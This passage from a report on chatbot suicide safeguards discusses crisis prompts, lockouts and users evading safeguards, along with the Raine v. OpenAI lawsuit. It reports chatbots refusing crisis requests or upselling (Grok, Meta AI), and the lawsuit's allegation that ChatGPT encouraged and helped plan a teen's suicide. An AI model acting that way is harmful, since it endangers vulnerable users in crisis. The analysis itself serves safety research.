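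Others were reluctant to turn to another person. A third of respondents feared being judged, and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. R38's distress concerned being LGBTQ+, which they had not told their family or friends. R30's only support was a boyfriend, and the crisis was about him. A countdown that directed either of them to "someone you trust" would point them to people they had reason to avoid.

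Helplines were not an easy alternative for these respondents. Just over half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they would often or always be likely to try one. 47 of the 53 said chatbots were often or always available in a crisis.

In the survey's most encouraging result, 60% of people went on to use a coping technique the chatbot had suggested (22%), seek professional care or talk to someone they knew, all of which the researchers class as helpful in a crisis. Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers consider less desirable but still a sign that the danger had eased. R49 described the chatbot as a bridge until they could ring their therapist in the morning.

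The survey can't show that the chatbot caused any of this. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through the website and newsletter of the nonprofit Mental Health America and asked each person about one memorable occasion. Anyone who died after such a conversation could not reply. The survey also didn't test a delay, so it doesn't show how many respondents would have given up if they had faced one, though R33's answer is a reason to expect that some would.

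A delay would also be harder on some people than others. About a third of respondents had household incomes below $30,000, and according to the paper, people with little access to care may depend on chatbots most. A lockout is easier to wait out for someone who has a therapist's mobile number.

### When easy access postpones human contact

A chatbot that is always available can also make it easier to tell nobody else. Sophie Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT instead of her therapist before she died by suicide, according to CrisisTalk. ChatGPT recommended the 988 line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her mother, journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins argues in the same report that someone who intends to die needs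 to reach a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

Reiley's explanation deserves weight because she knew her daughter, but nobody can know whether Rottenberg would have told her therapist, or no one, if ChatGPT had been slower or unavailable. Some people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey went on to call a friend. That doesn't disprove Reiley's account, because talking to a chatbot could prepare some people to speak to a person and give others just enough relief to put it off.

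One of the experts in that study, who runs a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, thought that human connection was more worthwhile because it was harder than turning to ChatGPT. Making the chatbot harder to use would not make human contact easier. If Mara is afraid of burdening her sister, she will still be afraid after a 60-second countdown. Helping her write "Are you up? I'm having a bad night" deals with the obstacle directly.

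Repeated use is a better reason to intervene than a single new chat. Ajmani and colleagues suggest watching for signs such as repeated crisis disclosures and continued avoidance of other people, then nudging the user towards wider support without limiting access. With Mara, the chatbot might ask on the third bad night whether anyone else knows, and offer to help her tell someone.

### When the limit is an accident

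Chatbots already lock people out for reasons unrelated to safety. Most companies cap how much a person can use their models, and the cap can take effect at any moment. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, Hepburn describes a test, apparently from early 2025, in which she told Claude that she was suicidal and needed help right away. Although she had a paid membership, she got a notice that she had reached her message limit for one model until 1 p.m. and might be able to continue on another. The notice, as she quotes it, contained no helpline number.

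The suicidal user who hit this cap saw a choice of models. A deliberately designed pause would at least have included a message about safety. Opening a new chat would not have helped, because a cap like this applies to the account.

Hart found something similar when he tested chatbots for The Verge in late 2025 (*Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*). He told each one that he was thinking of hurting himself and asked for a crisis line. Grok, made by xAI, sometimes refused to answer and prompted him to pay for higher limits, although he had hardly used it. Meta AI repeatedly replied that it couldn't help with the request. Meta attributed this to a technical fault and fixed it. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at Stanford, told Hart that people in acute distress may not be able to troubleshoot and may give up or take an unhelpful reply as confirmation that there is no hope.

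Some of this has improved. When Hepburn later tested Claude and Gemini with direct and indirect statements about suicide, both immediately gave crisis resources, including 988. She did not test an account that had reached its limit, so the test does not show whether the notice she received in 2025 has changed.

A company could add a local helpline to every message that announces a limit without building a detector. A person who has just lost access to the chatbot may need help from somewhere else. The company could also allow a few more messages when the one that reaches the limit mentions suicide. If Mara ran out of messages at 1:20, she could still write that the thoughts had come back and get an answer.

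## Whether prompts and delays push people to evade safeguards

A few extra messages help Mara only if she is willing to write that her suicidal thoughts have come back. She has already seen one helpline number tonight. If it frightened her or seemed useless, she may not mention suicide in the next chat, and the safeguard will have made her harder to help. This is a serious argument against prompts and delays, but there is little direct evidence for it.

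### Five ways a conversation can end

Suppose the chatbot shows Mara a banner and she stops typing two minutes later. She might have done any of five things.

| Response | What Mara does | What the company's chat records may show |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Never mentions suicide to the chatbot again | The chat ends, and any later ones look harmless |
| Rewording | Describes the same distress less directly in a new chat | The chat ends, and the next one raises no flag |
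| Changing memory settings | Turns memory off or moves to a temporary chat | The chat ends, and less carries over to the next one |
| Switching products | Opens another company's chatbot | The chat ends |
| Leaving for human help | Rings her sister | The chat ends |

Only Mara's call to her sister is clearly a success, and only if her sister answers. The other four actions count as evasion if Mara takes them to avoid a safeguard. But she might stop mentioning suicide because she feels better, or turn memory off because she shares her phone. The company could see in her account that she changed the setting, but not why.

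Some kinds of evasion are also more harmful than others. If Mara moves to a chatbot that handles the conversation better, she may be better off. If she rewords her distress, a good model may still notice it, but if she stops mentioning it, the chatbot has nothing to respond to.

Turning memory off may not keep the earlier conversation out of a new one, because ChatGPT can still use a safety summary. Mara might wrongly believe it had, and if she later found out, she would have a reason to stop using ChatGPT.

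### What chatbot users have described

The direct evidence is a few people's accounts. Tang and colleagues interviewed six users, one of whom switched to Gemini after a refusal from ChatGPT. U1 said a user can tell from a blunt refusal that something they wrote has set off the system. She didn't say she then changed her wording, but someone who knows what set off a safeguard is better able to avoid it. U3 came to accept that the machine was only being careful but "still felt like nobody could help me," and a person who feels that way might stop asking.

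Readers' remarks in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) suggest why some people confide in chatbots. Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specialises in suicide, owns the site. One reader, who had lost a partner to suicide, valued being able to tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts without anyone calling the police. Another had stopped confiding in family members after they called the police, and then tried Gemini, which by this reader's account offered only a hotline. These readers were already avoiding people whose reactions they feared, and could also stop confiding in a chatbot that reacts the same way.

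The first Koko trial comes closest to showing that people hide distress from software, because some users who said the app had misread them later reported using a crisis service. Users gave these two answers hours apart, so it is only an inference that they were already in crisis when they gave the first.

This evidence doesn't show how often people evade safeguards. Tang and colleagues interviewed six users, and people who comment on a website about suicide are not typical of chatbot users. Interviews also miss the people who matter most here, because those who have gone silent are unlikely to volunteer to talk about it. None of these accounts describes a banner at the start of a new chat or a timed pause before one.

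### Hiding suicidal thoughts from a therapist

Researchers know more about why people hide suicidal thoughts from therapists. In *"It Is Never Okay to Talk about Suicide"*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients who had hidden such thoughts to explain why. Seventy per cent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy. They most feared being hospitalised against their will, which some expected even if they admitted only to mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment also mattered, but less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled.

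Everyone in the study had concealed suicidal thoughts, so it can't show how common concealment is. Speaking of Suicide cites research in which half of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts within the week before their death. Freedenthal points out that some may have answered truthfully at the time. In another study she cites, only 45% of people who died by suicide had let anyone know, directly or indirectly, that they were thinking of it. She suspects that people tell chatbots more than they tell other people, though nobody has established this. If she is right, safeguards that discourage openness could reduce disclosure more with chatbots than with therapists.

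The comparison with therapy needs care because clients in Blanchard and Farber's study feared what their therapist might do, whereas a banner can't send anyone to hospital. The nearest equivalents in a chatbot are features that bring in another person, such as Meta's alerts to parents and its plan to contact emergency services when someone seems to be at imminent risk. A teenager distressed about their parents has an obvious reason to hide it from a system that may alert them. A helpline number is an intermediate case because it does nothing by itself, but some users believe that calling it could bring the police.

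The therapy research therefore supports the prediction that people will conceal more when a safeguard has consequences outside the chat than when they can ignore it. It gives much less reason to think that a dismissible banner leads people to conceal things.

### Changed vocabulary on Instagram

The best-known evidence of rewording comes from communities that promoted eating disorders on Instagram. Instagram blocked searches for some of their tags and put warnings on others. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had adopted altered versions of the restricted tags, and that the alterations grew more complex over time. Communities using the altered tags showed 15% to 30% more participation and support for the pro-eating-disorder content.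 Their posts also contained more material about self-harm and more signs of vulnerability.

This is good evidence that people will change their language to get around a restriction, and keep changing it. But Mara's situation differs in two important ways. Instagram users could copy new tags from one another, while Mara is alone with a chatbot. They also had a strong reason to adapt, because a blocked search cut them off from a community they wanted to find. The result is therefore more relevant to refusals and lockouts, which also take something away from the user, than to a helpline banner.

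The more worrying content under the altered tags also has two possible explanations. The restrictions may have made the communities more extreme, or people with a passing interest may have given up when their search failed, leaving the most committed members to post under the new tags. In the second case, the average post would look worse even if no individual had changed, and the restrictions would have worked for the people who left.

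### The dispute in Raine v. OpenAI

In the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide, both sides cite repeated referrals and evaded safeguards in their arguments. Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the family's lawyers.

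The family is suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also reports an allegation that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm. In an amended complaint that October, the family alleged that, to increase engagement, OpenAI had twice weakened its suicide safeguards before Adam's death.

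OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors dating back to several years before he first used the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he broke its terms of use by getting around protective measures, Storyboard18 reported.

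Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's response "disturbing". He objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI says the complaint quotes selectively from the chats. The full logs are under seal, so outsiders can't check either account.

Storyboard18 reports that the parents' suit also says Adam got past the safeguards. If so, the two sides disagree mainly about what that implies. OpenAI considers it misuse, while the family sees a safeguard that a distressed 16-year-old can get past as evidence of a defective product.

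The case can't show whether referrals cause evasion. Adam might have looked for a way around the safeguards because the referrals frustrated him, or he might have done so even if ChatGPT had never mentioned a helpline. The safeguards might also have failed without much effort on his part, in which case "evasion" is the wrong word. The count of 100 referrals doesn't help to choose between these explanations because it leaves out what else ChatGPT wrote in those replies and how Adam reacted.

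People who leave a chatbot to seek human help may not get it. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including ones he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Thubron adds that, by OpenAI's account, he said they had ignored him. OpenAI offers this as evidence that ChatGPT was not the cause of his death. If the account is accurate, another suggestion to talk to someone may have meant little to him.

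The Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026), dated 3 February, coordinated the case with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused all 12 until a trial judge was in place. Matthew Raine had opposed the coordination and OpenAI had supported it. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that lawyers told the court in July that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years.

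*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that, as of 18 October 2026, lawyers expected four more private suits to join. Eight state attorneys general had also filed separate suits that week, accusing OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims and alleging that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. By then, no trial date had been reported for the Raine case, nor any ruling on who was responsible for Adam's death.

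The litigation may also affect what chatbots remember. In asking the court to coordinate the cases, lawyers for other plaintiffs argued that features including persistent memory, which they said "stockpiled intimate personal details", made users dependent on ChatGPT. A safety note also depends on memory. A company that fears this argument could make its chatbot remember less, and Mara's second chat would then be more likely to start without any record of the first.

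### Whether the safeguard caused the evasion

If a company found that users who saw a crisis banner were twice as likely as other users to stop mentioning their feelings, the banner would not necessarily be the cause. The company shows banners to people who have given signs of being at risk, and those people may be more inclined to hide their feelings whatever the chatbot does. The people who denied suicidal thoughts in the week before they died did so without any chatbot prompting them.

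Varadarajan and colleagues asked survey participants whether a chatbot had ever normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among participants without active suicidal thoughts in the past year, 44.1% reported at least one of these, compared with 66.7% of those with such thoughts and 90.5% of the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year. How often people used chatbots made no detectable difference.

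A comparison of participants who had encountered this behaviour with those who hadn't would show worse health in the first group, even if the behaviour had done them no harm. Comparing people who did and didn't see a banner has the same weakness.

Resets are even harder to interpret because people open new chats for many ordinary reasons. If the company counted every new chat within an hour of a banner as evasion, the count would include many people who weren't avoiding anything.

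Random assignment would show which form of crisis referral leads to more evasion, but not whether showing any referral leads to more evasion than showing none. A company could not reasonably withhold every crisis resource from people who say they want to die, and SB 243 wouldn't allow it for companion chatbots. But a company could still assign people at random to different forms of referral, such as a banner with a reason and a banner without one.

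Companies have more room to run a controlled comparison when a user opens a new chat, because SB 243 doesn't expressly require a second referral after a reset. A company could take people who had seen a helpline in one chat and randomly choose which of them saw it again when they opened the next. Anyone who wrote about suicide in the new chat would get help as usual. Random assignment would make the two groups similar on average in distress, concern for privacy and desire to change the subject, so a difference in later evasion could be attributed to the second prompt.

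The company can't use its detector to count the people who avoid it. Asking users a week later whether they had held anything back, gone elsewhere or spoken to someone would identify some of them, but people who distrust the company would be the least likely to answer. An independent research team might get more honest replies.

### How much evasion would cancel the benefit

Prompts may be worth having even if they do cause some evasion. The calculation below uses only invented figures to show how much evasion would cancel out their benefit.

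Suppose that among 1,000 users who have recently mentioned suicidal thoughts, a prompt leads 20 more to contact human help. Suppose also that each extra contact has a benefit of 1 and each extra evasion does half as much harm. If the prompt causes *e* extra evasions, its net benefit is 20 − 0.5*e*, so it does net harm if it causes more than 40.

The cost of an evasion is the hardest of these figures to estimate, so the table varies it and keeps everything else the same.

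| Cost of one evasion, compared with the gain from one contact | Extra evasions at which the benefit disappears | Net benefit if the prompt causes 30 extra evasions |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 80 | +12.5 |
| Half | 40 | +5 |
| Equal | 20 | −10 |
| Double | 10 | −40 |

The 20 contacts and 30 evasions are the same in every row, but the prompt is worthwhile in the top two rows and harmful in the bottom two. So two people could agree on every fact about a prompt and still disagree about whether to keep it, because one thinks losing a person's trust is a minor setback and the other thinks it could be fatal.

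The calculation should count only the evasions that the prompt causes. Suppose 90 of the 1,000 users evade the safeguard after seeing the prompt, but 60 of them would have hidden their distress anyway. If each evasion does half as much harm as a contact does good, the 30 evasions caused by the prompt reduce its benefit from 20 contacts to 5. A company that blamed the prompt for all 90 would subtract 45 instead of 15, get −25, and might remove a prompt that was helping people.

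The figure of 20 contacts is within the range of results from other settings, but nobody has a comparable figure for evasion. The American search ads were followed by about six calls per 1,000 displays. In the first Koko trial, about 44 more people per 1,000 reported using a crisis service, by the more cautious of the two counts.

A trial with about 720 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in evasion from 60 to 100 per 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run a trial of this size, provided the researchers can recognise evasion when it happens.

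A single average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the participants at highest risk were the least keen on standard resources and handovers. If the 20 people who make contact are mostly in moderate distress, and those who go silent are mostly in serious danger, the lower rows of the table are the realistic ones. A trial would need to report results separately by level of risk.

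### What might make evasion more or less likely

Fear of being watched, and of what the watcher will do, is the best-supported cause of evasion. The evidence includes the therapy research and the many people who left the Quebec crisis site when it asked for a name. About a fifth of the participants surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues had used AI partly because they feared telling a professional. But only 5.9% gave distrust or fear of the care system as their most important reason, while 49.0% mainly wanted to avoid burdening people, being judged or other difficulties between people. Fear of surveillance may therefore be decisive for a minority. All of this evidence is about why people avoid humans and services, not why they avoid banners.

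A chatbot can't truthfully calm this fear by promising confidentiality if staff can review the conversation. Participants in the same survey rated openness about the limits of privacy at 4.34 out of 5 for importance, the second-highest score of the seven qualities. A line such as "Seeing this number doesn't alert anyone" would answer the fear directly, provided it is true. If someone is alerted, Mara should know that before she writes more.

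Surprise probably makes the fear worse. Several people Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a sensitive conversation begins. MHP4, a clinician, tells all her patients at the outset that she must act if they say something that makes her very concerned they will kill themselves. U1 favoured a short explanation, even if the app had to force people to go through it.

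A drawback of advance notice is that it also tells people what to leave out. Its effect on honesty may depend on how precise it is. Some of Blanchard and Farber's clients expected mild thoughts to put them in hospital. A therapist who explained the actual threshold for hospitalization might reassure them, while a vague warning could confirm their fears. The support for giving notice comes from opinions and this kind of reasoning, and neither group of researchers compared people who were warned with people who weren't.

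Repetition clearly wastes a prompt, but there is little evidence that it makes people hide their distress. Of the survey participants who had received generic or repetitive answers from a chatbot, 64% said it should not respond that way, and such answers were moderately correlated with worse outcomes (0.37). One respondent to the crisis survey by Ajmani and colleagues gave up and went to sleep after repeated advice to call a helpline. But being annoyed by a prompt or ignoring it is different from evading a safeguard. If Mara stops reading the banner by its tenth appearance, she may still write openly underneath it.

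Explaining a safeguard could discourage evasion or make it easier, depending on what is explained. Telling Mara the purpose of a message ("You mentioned suicide earlier, so I want you to have this") may keep her from feeling accused, but if she also learned which words set off the detector, she would have a list of words to avoid. U1's remark about learning what trips the system shows that users do draw such lessons, though it comes from only one person. Companies can explain what a safeguard does and who will find out if it is triggered, without publishing what triggers it.

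Giving people a choice could plausibly reduce evasion, because someone who can say no has less need to hide. U5 suggested that a chatbot check its understanding by asking "Am I right?" before it acts. Mara could then correct a misunderstanding openly instead of starting again with different words. Survey respondents rated being asked what kind of help they wanted 4.07 out of 5 for importance. This support is weak because none of it measures evasion, but offering the choice takes little effort.

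Mara also has to be able to refuse a choice without disappointing anyone. MHP3 proposed that a chatbot give the user a list of resources and later ask whom they had called, relying on people's dislike of letting down an AI they feel close to. This might get some people to call. But the old no-suicide contracts relied on a similar feeling, and it could backfire. If Mara hadn't called, she might say she had, or avoid the chatbot so that it couldn't ask. Asking "Did you get a chance to call anyone? It's fine if not" would make it easier for her to tell the truth.
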